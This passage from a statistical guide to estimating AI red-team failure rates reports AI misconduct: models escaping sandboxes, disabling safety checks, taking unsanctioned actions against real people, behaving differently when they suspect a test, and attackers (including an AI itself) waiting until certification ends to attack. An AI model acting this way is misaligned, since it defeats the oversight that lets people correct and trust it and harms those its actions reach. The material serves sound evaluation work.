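As the paper points out, the fitted a and b are specific to the chosen set of requests, and a different set could give a different forecast. The formula also implies that every request eventually fails, because a Beta distribution puts no probability on a rate of exactly zero. If outside safeguards make some failures impossible, the true share of requests that fail will level off below 100%. The tests stopped at 1,000 tries, so they provide little evidence about forecasts for a million. The 30 sessions of the running example don't give SABER the repeated tries it needs, since the testers drew each script at random and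 did not set out to repeat any.

### When nobody is sure that trials are independent

To use any of these models, the team has to know or guess which trials belong together. Sometimes it has only a general doubt, such as that the whole list happens to contain easy scripts or that the scoring process has stopped recording failures. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show how to give that doubt a probability and include it in the calculation.

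They use a model of dependent trials that Jerome Klotz published in 1973. Besides the failure rate θ, it has a second parameter λ, the probability that a failure follows a failure. If λ equals θ, the trials are independent. If λ is larger, failures and successes both come in runs. The probability of n clean trials is

$$(1-\theta)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)\,\theta}{1-\theta}\right)^{n-1}.$$

When λ = θ, this becomes the usual (1−θ)^n. When λ = 1, every trial repeats the first result, and the probability of a clean test is 1−θ however large n is, so a model with a 5% failure rate would pass 95% of the time.

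The assessor states a prior for θ and a probability that the trials are positively correlated, but doesn't have to specify how strong the correlation is or which failure rates it goes with. As in other forms of conservative Bayesian inference, the method then finds the case least favourable to the claim. If the claim is that θ is below some limit, the least favourable case combines rates above the limit with perfect correlation, because a model like that would still be likely to produce a test with no failures.

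In the running example, the theorem shows how much a small doubt reduces the expert's confidence. The table gives the probability that the failure rate is below 1.5%, starting from the expert's Beta(1,199) prior. In the last column, the expert allows a 1% chance that the trials are positively correlated.

| Clean trials | Trials certainly independent | Worst case with 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.1% | 95.1% |
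| 30 | 96.9% | 96.3% |
| 200 | 99.8% | 97.9% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 94.4% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 66% |

After about 200 clean trials, further clean trials reduce the worst-case confidence, because a clean run of 10,000 independent trials is improbable even at most of the low rates the expert believes in. At a rate of 0.1%, its probability is less than 1 in 20,000, whereas perfectly correlated trials with a rate just above 1.5% would produce it 98% of the time. A longer clean run therefore makes it harder to dismiss the suspicion that something is wrong with the test.

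Salako and Zhao found the same rise and fall with three Beta priors that each had a mean of one failure in 10,000. They allowed a 5% chance of positive correlation and a 5% chance of negative correlation, in which failures and successes tend to alternate. Only the positive correlation made a noticeable difference.

If the expert has stronger doubts that the trials are independent, even a short test with no failures can lower confidence. In the running example, if the expert allows a 4.9% chance that the trials are positively correlated, 30 clean sessions lower the worst-case confidence from 95.1% to 94.6%.

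When a claimed failure rate is very low, nearly all of its apparent precision can come from certainty that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, consider software that has passed 100,000 tests. In their example, an assessor who is certain that the tests are independent can be 99% sure that the failure rate is below 0.0047%. If the assessor instead gives positive correlation a probability of 0.35%, the 99% limit rises to 10%.

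Confidence doesn't collapse in this way if the assessor has good reason to think the software might never fail, such as a safeguard outside the model, because a system that never fails would also explain an endless run without failures.

A few failures can help, because a mixture of failures and successes rules out perfect correlation and shows that the test can detect a failure. Salako and Zhao find that, after some isolated failures, a long enough clean run can bring the worst-case confidence close to certainty if the initial doubt about independence was not too strong. But each failure also greatly increases the number of clean trials needed.

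These are worst cases, so 66% is not the most reasonable estimate after 10,000 clean trials. The method puts the whole 1% doubt on perfect correlation and on the most damaging failure rates. Klotz's model is also simple, in that it links each trial only to the one before it, whereas rewordings of one script may be scattered throughout a test.

Still, a team can use the calculation to decide where to focus its effort. For 30 sessions, a 1% doubt lowers confidence by about half a percentage point, and more clean sessions remain worth having. A team that plans thousands of automated trials would gain more by looking for reasons why they might all come out clean together. Planted failures and fresh sessions also help with this, and using scripts from many unrelated families makes it less likely that the whole list is easy.

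## Check whether the failure rate is changing

Even if the 30 sessions are fully interchangeable, the posterior applies only to the model the team tested, under the attacks it tried, during the weeks of testing. The failure rate after release can differ because attackers learn, the developer changes the model, the model behaves differently when a session looks like a test, or real inputs differ from the test inputs.

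### Plot the failures by time and by tester

A change during the test is the easiest to catch because it can leave a pattern in the results. The team plots the running total of failures in the order it ran the trials. If the rate is stable, the total climbs at a roughly steady pace. The plot should also mark every update to the model or its filters and show each tester's results separately. A jump right after an update suggests that the update caused it, while a jump in one tester's results suggests that the tester has found an attack that works.

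With few failures, a plot can seem to show a change in the failure rate just by chance. If the trials are exchangeable, the 435 possible placements of two failures in 30 trials are equally probable. Both failures fall in the second half of the test in 105 of these (24%) and in the last ten trials in 45 (10%), so neither pattern is strong evidence of a change. Six failures would all fall in the second half only 0.8% of the time. The team should choose where to split the results before seeing them, for instance at each update, because someone who tries every split will often find one that looks odd.

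Suppose all six failures come in the last 15 trials. The Beta rule ignores their order and gives a mean of 22% with a uniform prior and 3.0% with the expert's Beta(1,199). The last 15 trials alone, with a uniform prior, give 41%. If whatever changed is still in place, 41% is the best guide to the next session, and the other two figures are too low, partly because they include trials from before the change.

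### Attackers adapt

A fixed list of attacks measures how well a model resists the attacks people knew about when they wrote the list. After release, attackers can study the defence and work around it.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured this effect for 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but attackers who adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Against two of the defences, ready-made attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Human attackers in a competition with over 500 participants also broke both, with 265 successful attacks on one and 178 on the other.

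These figures describe determined attackers. Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers had ample computing power, and tested whether each defence could be broken rather than how much effort it would take. Each success with an adapted attack also came at the end of a search, so it is closer to a successful campaign than to a failure in a single trial. A typical attacker would succeed less often, at least until someone publishes a working attack and others copy it.

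With a uniform prior, two failures in 200 ready-made attacks give a posterior mean of 1.5% and a 95% upper credible bound of 3.1%, but neither figure accounts for an attacker who adapts. Another thousand attacks from the same list would narrow the posterior without making it any more relevant to such an attacker.

To see the difference, the team has to run some campaigns and compute a separate posterior for their success rate. A few campaigns may be enough if the rate is high. If three independent campaigns all succeed, a uniform prior gives a 95% probability that the success rate per campaign is above 47%.

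The length of the campaign matters when comparing one year's result with the next. A UK government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reports that the time the institute's red-teamers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. Every system they tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass. A team that always stopped after an hour could have seen its success rate fall from nearly 100% to nearly zero, even though an attacker who kept trying for several hours would still have got through.

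### Attackers who wait for the test to end

An attacker who knows about the test can also wait until it is over to attack. Singh proves how much damage this strategy can do. The attacker in Singh's model can be the AI system itself or an outsider who controls something the system reads, such as the responses of its tools.

An evaluator watches trials one at a time and issues a certificate once the evidence for a low failure rate is strong enough. Let S₀ be the trial at which a system that nobody is attacking would get its certificate, n the total number of trials before and after certification, and v the probability of a failure in a trial under active attack. The attacker stays inactive until the certificate arrives, then attacks every time. The expected number of failures after certification is

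$$v\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(n-S_0)_+\bigr],$$

where the subscript + means that a negative difference counts as zero. The proof is short. Before certification, the evaluator sees exactly what an unattacked system would have produced, so the certificate arrives at the same time. In every later trial, the probability of failure is v.

This holds for any statistical test, including ones that adapt or use secret random choices. Singh also proves that no other strategy gives the attacker more failures against one standard test, which adds a fixed amount of evidence for each clean trial and subtracts a fixed amount for each failure. This second result requires that an attack raises the failure probability, does not affect later trials and can be used without limit.

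Suppose that the laboratory releases the password-guarding model if 30 sessions are clean, and that 1,000 uninspected attack sessions follow. If the unattacked failure rate is 0.5% and the rate under active attack is 20%, the expected number of extra leaks is

$$1{,}000 \times (0.20-0.005) \times 0.86 \approx 168.$$

The factor 0.86 is the probability that an unattacked model passes the test. Requiring 300 clean sessions would lower the total to 43, but only because a model with a true rate of 0.5% would then fail 78% of the time. No test, however long, can give a lower total for the same chance of passing an unattacked model.

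The result assumes that the attacker can tell when the certificate is issued and still has access afterwards, and that nobody inspects the system or withdraws the certificate after that point. It also assumes that the attacker, while inactive, doesn't change any observation or any pattern among the observations. Singh doesn't show that such attackers are common. But if a team suspects that one exists, the team's clean sessions are no evidence either way, because they were equally probable with and without the attacker.

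Singh's experiments suggest that the first assumption is plausible. A language model acting as the attacker was not told when certification happened and got only noisy hints, which read "review" 80% of the time during the assessment and 20% of the time afterwards. On average, it estimated the probability that certification was over at 0.07 during the assessment and 0.74 afterwards, and it concentrated its attacks in the later period. In a separate randomised trial with a simulated banking agent, switching on the attack after certification caused 1.98 more security violations per four tasks (95% interval 1.67 to 2.29).

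The remedy is to keep inspecting after certification. When a monitor kept watching and could permanently revoke the certificate, violations fell from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 task opportunities, even though the attacker could see the monitor's rule and its current score. Revocation also reduced the number of tasks the agent carried out, which presumably explains part of the drop. Singh proves that with this kind of monitoring, excess failures grow roughly with the square root of the number of trials. A hundred times as many trials would then allow about ten times as many excess failures, instead of a hundred times as many.

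### New versions of the model

A prior based on past results may describe a model that has since been replaced. Anthropic tested several of its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what a model can reach, and counted the scenarios in which a model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox. The rate was 39% for Claude Mythos 5 and 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2 (Pogorelec, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

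Suppose a red team had recorded 78 failures in 200 of its own scenarios on the older model and used all 200 results in its prior for the newer one. If one of 30 new scenarios then produced a failure, the posterior mean would be 34%, about 11 times the rate Anthropic measured. A prior predictive check would reveal the mismatch, because under that prior the probability of at most one failure in 30 scenarios is about 1 in 50,000. But as with the expert's prior, the check would often miss a smaller rise in the failure rate.

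A different predecessor, Claude Opus 5.5, would have given a much better prior. It had a rate of 3.3% in the same test, and Anthropic described it in a system card seven weeks before releasing Mythos 5.2. But an outsider could not have known from the names or dates alone that Opus 5.5 was the better guide.

A new version can improve on some behaviours and get worse on others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that in long conversations the model handled biological weapons better than Opus 5 did, but surveillance and influence operations worse. A team therefore shouldn't apply one correction factor to every behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also lists among its limitations that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. If they did, a trend across past versions would be a poor guide.

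A version number may not identify what the team tested. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that these two products are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so their failure rates can differ. Testers also often work with an early copy. The evaluation group METR (2026) assessed the research abilities of an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 and dated its observations 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 addresses this by using the final snapshots unless it says otherwise and stating which configuration each test used. It also reports that the safety instructions on Anthropic's website improved the model's handling of harmful requests, so a test without them would have overstated the failure rate for people who use the website.

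### Separate the versions, then discount the old trials

When something changes, the simplest response is to start a new count. Suppose the developer altered a filter after trial 15, and both leaks in the 30 sessions came later. With a uniform prior for each version, the posterior mean is 5.9% before the change and 18% after it, and the probability that the newer version has the higher rate is 89%. With the expert's Beta(1,199) prior for each version, the means are 0.47% and 1.4%, and the probability is 88%. The expert's prior may therefore greatly understate the increase in the leak rate, even though it barely changes the probability that the rate increased.

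Starting again from nothing wastes information if the change was small. A compromise is the discount used earlier for last year's sessions, with each old trial counting as a fraction w of a new one. If the old version had k₀ failures in n₀ trials and the starting prior was Beta(a,b), the prior for the new version is

$$\text{Beta}\bigl(a+wk_0,\; b+w(n_0-k_0)\bigr).$$

Statisticians call this a power prior because it raises the likelihood of the old results to the power w. The next table starts from a uniform prior and an old version with no failures in 200 trials.

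| Weight of each old trial | Upper bound before new trials | Upper bound after 0 of 30 new trials | Mean after 2 of 30 new trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 2.9% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.1 | 13.3% | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| 0 | 95% | 9.2% | 9.4% |

At full weight, the old record affects the estimate almost exactly as the expert's prior does. At one-tenth weight, it counts as only 20 trials, so the new results have the most influence on the estimate.

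Results from past versions can help the team choose w. Suppose the rate has averaged 2% across versions and has typically changed by about 2 percentage points from one version to the next. Knowing the old version's rate exactly would then be worth only about 48 trials on the new one. Two hundred old trials would be worth about 38 new ones, so w would be roughly one-fifth. This estimate needs results from several versions, and after a swing like the one from 39% to 3.1%, it would give the old trials very little weight.

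Discounting old results reduces their weight but doesn't change their mean, so it can't fully correct a prior centered on the wrong failure rate. In the Mythos example, with one failure in 30 new scenarios, giving the old results one-tenth weight produces a posterior mean of 19%, while dropping them produces 6%. When a check shows that old and new results conflict, the team should drop the old ones or use a mixture, rather than look for a weight that makes the answer acceptable.

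If a developer updates a model every few days, the team can't easily group trials by version. It can instead multiply all earlier counts by a number slightly below one, such as 0.95, each time it adds a trial. The record then never counts as more than 1/(1−0.95) = 20 trials. If the starting prior is uniform and isn't discounted, the upper bound can't fall below 13.3%, no matter how many trials in a row pass without a failure. To justify a smaller upper bound, the team has to argue that the updates don't change the failure rate.

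### When the model suspects a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in one test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than expected.

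The 96% figure measures how often the model raised the possibility of a test, not how often the thought changed what the model did or what the failure rate would have been without it. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are monitored. The concern is therefore real, but this finding doesn't provide a number for correcting a red team's count either.

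AISI also had models try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions. This test measured what the models could do when told to try, not their failure rate in use. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. 凤凰网 notes that this figure excludes the runs in which the model refused, which were 64% of all its runs, and that the version tested had its safeguards switched off. If refusals were equally common in the weakest sandbox, about 16% of all runs there ended in an undetected escape. Anthropic's 3.1%, by contrast, measured how often the model went outside a sandbox in scenarios designed to reveal its tendencies.

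As a worst case for test awareness, suppose the model suspects a test in a share u of the trials and never fails in those, fails at rate θ in the others, and never suspects a test in real use. A trial is then clean with probability 1−(1−u)θ, just as if a judge missed a share u of all failures. With a uniform prior and 30 clean trials, the upper bound on θ rises from 9.2% to 16% if u is 43%, and to 91% if u is 96%. With the expert's Beta(1,199) prior and u at 96%, the bound is 1.49%, the same as before the test, so the expert has learned almost nothing from the trials.

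The 43% comes from an Anthropic system card cited in cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigation of Mythos 5.2's internal states found that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's audits of the model, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the card doesn't give the size or direction of the effect on behaviour, which are both needed for a correction.

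Believing that it is in a test may make a model behave worse rather than better. During a cybersecurity test by AISI, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The test deliberately gave the model internet access, and the safeguards used in Anthropic's general releases were off. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, so a red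 team shouldn't exclude a failure from the count for that reason.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. The improvement could come from better training or from greater awareness of being evaluated. Either could also explain the fall from 39% to 3.1% in Anthropic's sandbox test. Better training should benefit users as well, but if the fall came from evaluation awareness, the failure rate in use could be much higher than 3.1%.

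To find out whether the model behaves differently when it suspects a test, the team has to vary the test itself, for instance by running matched sessions with and without obvious signs of a test, such as invented company names. A plot of the team's results can't show this, because a model that suspects every session produces a steady record. If the failure rates differ, the rate from the realistic sessions is the better guide, but with 15 sessions of each kind, only a large difference would be noticeable. Using many kinds of test may help less than it seems. Kaur points out that if a model adopts a single strategy whenever it infers that it is being tested, all the results depend on that one choice, so together they can't reveal more than that choice does.

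### Inputs that the test never covered

Nothing about the model or the attackers has to change for the rate in use to differ from the rate under test. Suppose that a share c of the sessions in use are of the kind that the team tested, and the rest are of other kinds. The overall failure rate is

$$\theta_{\text{use}} = c\,\theta_{\text{test}} + (1-c)\,\theta_{\text{other}}.$$

The trials are evidence about the first rate on the right. They give no direct information about the second, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If the expert's upper bound of 1.3% applies to 90% of sessions, the bound for all of them is

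$$0.9 \times 1.3\% + 0.1 \times 100\% \approx 11.2\%.$$

More clean trials can't bring this below 10%. It would fall below 2% only if the tested kind made up at least 99.3% of use. If nobody knows c, a clean test puts no bound on the failure rate in use.

In practice, people usually assume that a model fails on unfamiliar inputs about as often as it did in testing, rather than every time. According to Kaur, this inference needs two conditions besides a large enough sample. The test inputs must represent those in use, and good results must reflect a general property of the model rather than familiarity with the test. A model trained on a public list of attacks might pass every one of them and still fail on new ones. Testing with attacks the developer has never seen guards against this better than testing with more from the list.

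If the team knows what kinds of input the model will receive and in what proportions, it can estimate a failure rate for each kind and take a weighted average. With 30 trials, this soon becomes impractical. Split across five families, they leave six sessions each, and six clean sessions give an upper bound of 35% per family under a uniform prior. The proportions can also change after release. In the earlier example with five families, one had an estimated failure rate of 25% and the others 1.4%, which averages 6.1% if attackers use all five equally. If attackers find the weak family and use only that one, the failure rate in use rises to 25% even though the model hasn't changed.

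Observing real use is the most direct way to close the gap. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 reports that the company's internal monitoring caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and in very rare cases launching helper agents with the checks disabled. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs monitored. The figure counts only what the monitor caught, and it is a rate per output. If each session contained a hundred outputs and no session had more than one such case, nearly 1% of sessions could be affected.

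If privacy rules allow, a red team can apply its definition of a failure to sessions from real use. If it draws thirty sessions at random and finds no leak, the upper bound is again 9.2%, but it now applies to the inputs people actually sent. Most of those sessions will be harmless, so the bound is of little use for estimating the failure rate under attack. To estimate that rate, the team has to sample from sessions that look like attempts to get the password, and the filter that selects them will miss attacks that don't fit its criteria.

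## Decide when to stop and what may be claimed

Double reading, unrelated scripts and fresh campaigns all cost money, so a team has to decide how many trials to run. Many teams decide as they go, stopping after a bad result or continuing after an unclear one. This usually doesn't harm a Beta posterior, although it is considered a serious fault in classical statistics.

### Why the posterior ignores the stopping rule

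Raiffa explained the reason to Fienberg with a sample of nine failures followed by one success. For a red team, think of these as the attacker's failures and success, so the model holds out nine times and then leaks. One tester planned ten attempts. Another planned to continue until the first success, which came on the tenth. If each attempt succeeds with probability θ, the probabilities of one success in ten planned attempts and of a first success on the tenth are

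$$10\,\theta(1-\theta)^9 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \theta(1-\theta)^9.$$

The factor of 10 doesn't contain θ, so it drops out of the posterior. With a uniform prior, both testers get Beta(2,10), which has a mean of 17%.

A classical test gives the two testers different answers because it takes into account results that could have occurred but didn't. Suppose both ask whether θ could be as high as 30%. At that rate, a tester who planned ten attempts would see at most one success 15% of the time, while a tester who waited for the first success would need ten or more attempts 4% of the time. With the usual 5% cutoff, only the second tester can reject 30%, although both saw the same ten results. Raiffa told Fienberg that he had taught the dangers of such "optional stopping" at Columbia but no longer believed in them.

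Analysts can ignore the reason for stopping if it depends only on the results already counted, or on something unrelated to the failure rate, such as the budget. They need to account for it if it carries information that the count leaves out, as when a tester stops early because a developer has mentioned a known hole in the filter.

Letting a team continue testing after a failure and stop once the posterior reaches its target makes a borderline model more likely to pass. Suppose the team uses a uniform prior and requires a 95% posterior probability that the failure rate is below 5%. If no failures are allowed, this takes 58 trials, and a model whose true failure rate is exactly 5% has a 5% chance of passing. If the team can instead continue after a failure and stop as soon as the posterior probability reaches 95%, the same model has an 11% chance of passing within 152 trials. With an unlimited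 budget, it would eventually pass. The posterior is still correct for anyone who holds the prior, but a regulator who wants a fixed pass rate for borderline models has to limit in advance the number of trials and how often the team checks the results.

### Stopping is harmless, but leaving out trials is not

The stopping principle applies only if the team reports every trial. If the true failure rate is 5%, a test of 30 trials has a 21% chance of finding no failures. A laboratory that runs five such tests has a 70% chance of getting at least one clean result to publish. Restarting the count after each failure is just as misleading, because at the same rate the team would reach 30 clean trials in a row after about 73 trials on average. A restart is reasonable after a real change to the model, but the report should still include the earlier count.

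Choosing attacks based on earlier results also breaks the method. Suppose the first leak comes in session 10, and the tester spends the other 20 sessions on variants of that script, 10 of which work. The total is then 11 failures in 30 sessions, which describes neither the original list nor a campaign. Since the stopping rule doesn't matter, the team can close the count at one failure in ten and record the other 20 sessions separately as the start of a campaign.

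### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a software package from the UK AI Security Institute for deciding during a test when to stop. It recalculates the credible interval as results arrive and stops the test when the interval is narrower than a chosen width. By default, it stops when a 97% interval spans less than five percentage points. The rule applies to repeated tries at one prompt and to the average over a group of prompts. If the interval never gets that narrow, the package can stop the test once further trials barely shrink it.

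Pilditch tested the package on nine combinations of score type and performance level, each with about 2,000 planned trials. Pilditch ran every trial and recorded where the package would have stopped. Stopping there would have skipped between 57% and 97% of the trials and changed the average score by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The package would have skipped fewer trials with yes-or-no scores (59% to 84%) than with continuous ones (93% to 97%), because a continuous score gives more information per trial.

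These savings don't carry over to rare failures. An interval five percentage points wide can't distinguish a failure rate of 0.5% from one of 3%. Pilditch recognises that a few early zeros can make an estimate look more precise than it is, so the package makes its stopping rule stricter when the estimated rate falls below 1%, by multiplying the interval's width by five. In a simplified version with one rate and a uniform prior, 68 clean trials would satisfy the ordinary rule and 348 would satisfy the stricter one. None of the nine main tests had a rate low enough to trigger this safeguard, although a separate analysis examined it. The method also requires exchangeable trials in random order, and in one simulation its 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time.

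### How many trials a claim needs

A red team usually has a limit in mind, so it can calculate the number of trials directly. Atzinger and Brooks (1972), in *Comparison of Bayesian and Classical Analysis for a Class of Decision Problems*, recommended the Beta posterior to the US Army for this purpose. The Army wanted the probability that a missile met a required hit rate, which a classical confidence interval doesn't give. Atzinger and Brooks also showed the risk of a strong prior. With ten test firings, a prior that expected five hits in six reduced the typical error if the true hit rate was above one half, but increased it considerably if the rate was lower.

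For a prior of Beta(1,b) and n clean trials, the posterior probability that the failure rate is below a limit x is 1−(1−x)^(b+n). Setting this to at least 95% and solving for n gives

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-x)} - b.$$

For a limit of 1%, the first term is 298.07. The uniform prior has b = 1, so it requires 298 clean trials. The expert's prior has b = 199 and requires 100, so the expert's judgment takes the place of 198 trials.

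| To be 95% sure that the rate is below | Clean trials, uniform prior | Clean trials, expert prior |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 58 | 0 |
| 1% | 298 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 2,994 | 2,796 |

The expert prior saves 198 trials whether the limit is 1% or 0.1%, but that is two-thirds of the trials needed for a 1% limit and only 7% of those needed for 0.1%. An expert prior of this strength therefore helps most with moderate claims, and a team that wants to show a very low rate still has to run most of the trials.

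A plan that allows no failures will also reject many good models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would get through 298 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. If the team accepts one failure, it needs 472 trials under the uniform prior and 274 under the expert's. If it accepts two, it needs 627 and 429. Even a team that fully trusts the expert would therefore need 399 more trials without a leak after two leaks in the first 30.

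### A release rule from the costs of the two errors

The 95% in these calculations is a convention, and the team can replace it with a figure based on costs. Kaur starts from two possible mistakes, releasing an unsafe model and delaying an acceptable one. Let L be the cost of the first divided by the cost of the second, and u the posterior probability that the model is unsafe. Releasing has an expected cost of uL, and delaying has an expected cost of 1−u. The team should release if

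$$uL \le 1-u, \qquad\text{which means}\qquad u \le \frac{1}{1+L}.$$

Requiring 95% confidence is the same as treating an unsafe release as 19 times as bad as a delay (L = 19). If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad, the team needs 99% confidence. With a 1% limit on the failure rate, reaching that confidence takes 459 clean trials under the uniform prior and 261 under the expert's.

In the running example, the expert's prior gives a 10% probability that the failure rate is above 1% after 30 clean sessions. Releasing the model is then reasonable only if an unsafe release would be at most nine times as bad as a delay. After two leaks, the probability is 60%, and release is reasonable only if a delay would be worse than an unsafe release. With a uniform prior, the probability is 73% even after 30 clean sessions, so release is again reasonable only if a delay would be worse.

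This rule treats a failure rate of 1.1% and a rate of 30% as equally bad. If each leak does about the same damage, a better approach is to estimate the number of leaks by multiplying the posterior mean by the expected number of attacks. For 1,000 attack sessions after release, the estimate after the clean test is 4.3 leaks under the expert's prior and 31 under the uniform prior. The team should release the model if that many leaks would do less harm than holding it back.

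### What more trials would be worth

An analyst can also use Raiffa and Schlaifer's method to value a test before anyone runs it. Raiffa drew the problem for Fienberg as a tree with four moves. The decision maker chooses a test, chance determines its result, the decision maker chooses an action, and chance reveals the true rate. To value a test, the analyst averages over its possible results, using the posterior that each would produce. Schlaifer called the distribution of these future posterior estimates "pre-posterior".

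*Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) defines the expected value of sample information as the improvement in expected utility from deciding after the new data instead of now. Suppose that M attacks will follow a release, and that holding the model back costs as much as D leaks. If μ is the current posterior mean, and μ_j is the mean after j failures in the new test, the value of the test, measured in leaks, is

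$$V = \min(D,\,M\mu) - \sum_j P(j)\,\min(D,\,M\mu_j).$$

Each minimum is the loss from the better action, and P(j) comes from the Beta-Binomial formula. The next table starts from the 30 clean sessions and uses M = 1,000 and D = 10, so the break-even failure rate is 1%.

| Further test | Value with expert prior, in leaks | Value with uniform prior, in leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 sessions | 0.03 | 0 |
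| 200 sessions | 0.17 | 0.92 |
| Perfect knowledge of the rate | 0.43 | 1.41 |

Under the expert's prior, the team would release the model now, and 30 more sessions would change that decision only if at least two failed (a 1.3% probability). If a leak costs $100,000, those sessions are worth about $2,600. Under the uniform prior, the team would hold the model back, and 30 more sessions could not change that decision, because even if all were clean, the mean estimated failure rate would still be 1.6%. Two hundred more sessions could change it, and they would be worth almost $100,000.

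The last row is an upper limit on what any test could be worth. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026), a framework for funding AI projects, makes the same point. It recommends against a pilot if the specific experiment planned would cost more than its information is worth, unless there is another stated reason to run it.

*Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* advises stopping when the value of the next group of patients falls below its cost. In the table, the next 30 sessions are worth nothing under the uniform prior, but the next 200 are worth a lot, so a team that considers only the next 30 would stop too soon. The expert's confidence also lowers the apparent value of 200 sessions from 0.92 to 0.17. An overconfident expert can discourage the trials that would expose the mistake, so the team should also calculate the value of testing under a weaker prior.

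### What a clean result can prove

Kaur's July 2026 paper works out in advance which claims a clean test can support. It compares an unacceptable failure rate p with an acceptable one, rp, where r is a fraction such as one half. The likelihood ratio of n clean trials is

$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^{n} \approx e^{-np(1-r)}.$$

Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior odds of the unacceptable rate by Λ, so a smaller ratio is stronger evidence of safety. Suppose the team needs a ratio of at most τ. The release rule above determines τ, which is 1/L divided by the prior odds. If the team can afford at most N trials, setting Λ equal to τ and solving for p gives the lowest rate at which a clean test can provide that much evidence:

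$$p_{\min} \approx \frac{-\ln\tau}{N(1-r)}.$$

With 100,000 trials, a clean result can halve the odds that the failure rate is p rather than p/2 only if p is at least about 1.4 in 100,000. With the running example's 30 trials, the exact formula gives a minimum p of 4.5%.

Kaur's table of claims gives the number of clean trials each claim needs. The table's odds compare the rate at the top of each column with half that rate.

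| Claim | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is below a calculated 95% upper bound | any number | any number | any number | any number |
| The odds of the higher rate fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model at this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

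Thirty clean trials support only the first claim at any of these rates. The largest public test set that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, enough for every claim in the 1% column but only the first two in the 0.1% column. At 0.001%, even 100,000 trials support only an upper bound. For behaviours this rare, Kaur wants laboratories to admit that clean tests can't certify safety and to state what other evidence they rely on.

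Comparing two models takes even more trials. If an old model fails on 1% of prompts and a new one fails half as often, a laboratory needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

Kaur argues that critics go too far when they dismiss safety benchmarks, and points out that at a 1% failure rate, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful output. The calculation is right, but at that rate a single harmful output also favours the safer model, though less strongly than a clean result does. A model with a 1% rate would produce about five harmful outputs in 520, and one with a 0.5% rate would produce between two and three. At a rate of 0.1%, a single harmful output does point towards danger, and it carries 1.7 times as much evidence as a clean result.

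The table depends on several assumptions:

- The trials are approximately independent. Related prompts reduce their effective number and so raise the totals.
- The acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one. If the alternative is a model that never fails, a tenfold change at 1% takes only 230 clean trials instead of 458.
- The rates at the top of the columns are hypothetical, so a laboratory still has to argue for the column it uses.
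- The test resembles real use. Kaur measured the wording of two public attack sets and found their prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 real user queries. Those queries were ordinary conversations, however, so the gap between the test sets and real attacks is still unknown.

The calculation for campaigns also requires their success rates against unsafe and acceptable models. A laboratory can estimate the rate against unsafe models by attacking a model known to be unsafe. The rate against acceptable models is harder to estimate because it requires a model known to be acceptable. If both rates are 90%, an unsuccessful campaign gives no evidence about whether the model is unsafe or acceptable.

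### Failure rates too low to count

Two recent methods estimate rare failures without waiting for them to occur. Both use information that a simple count discards.

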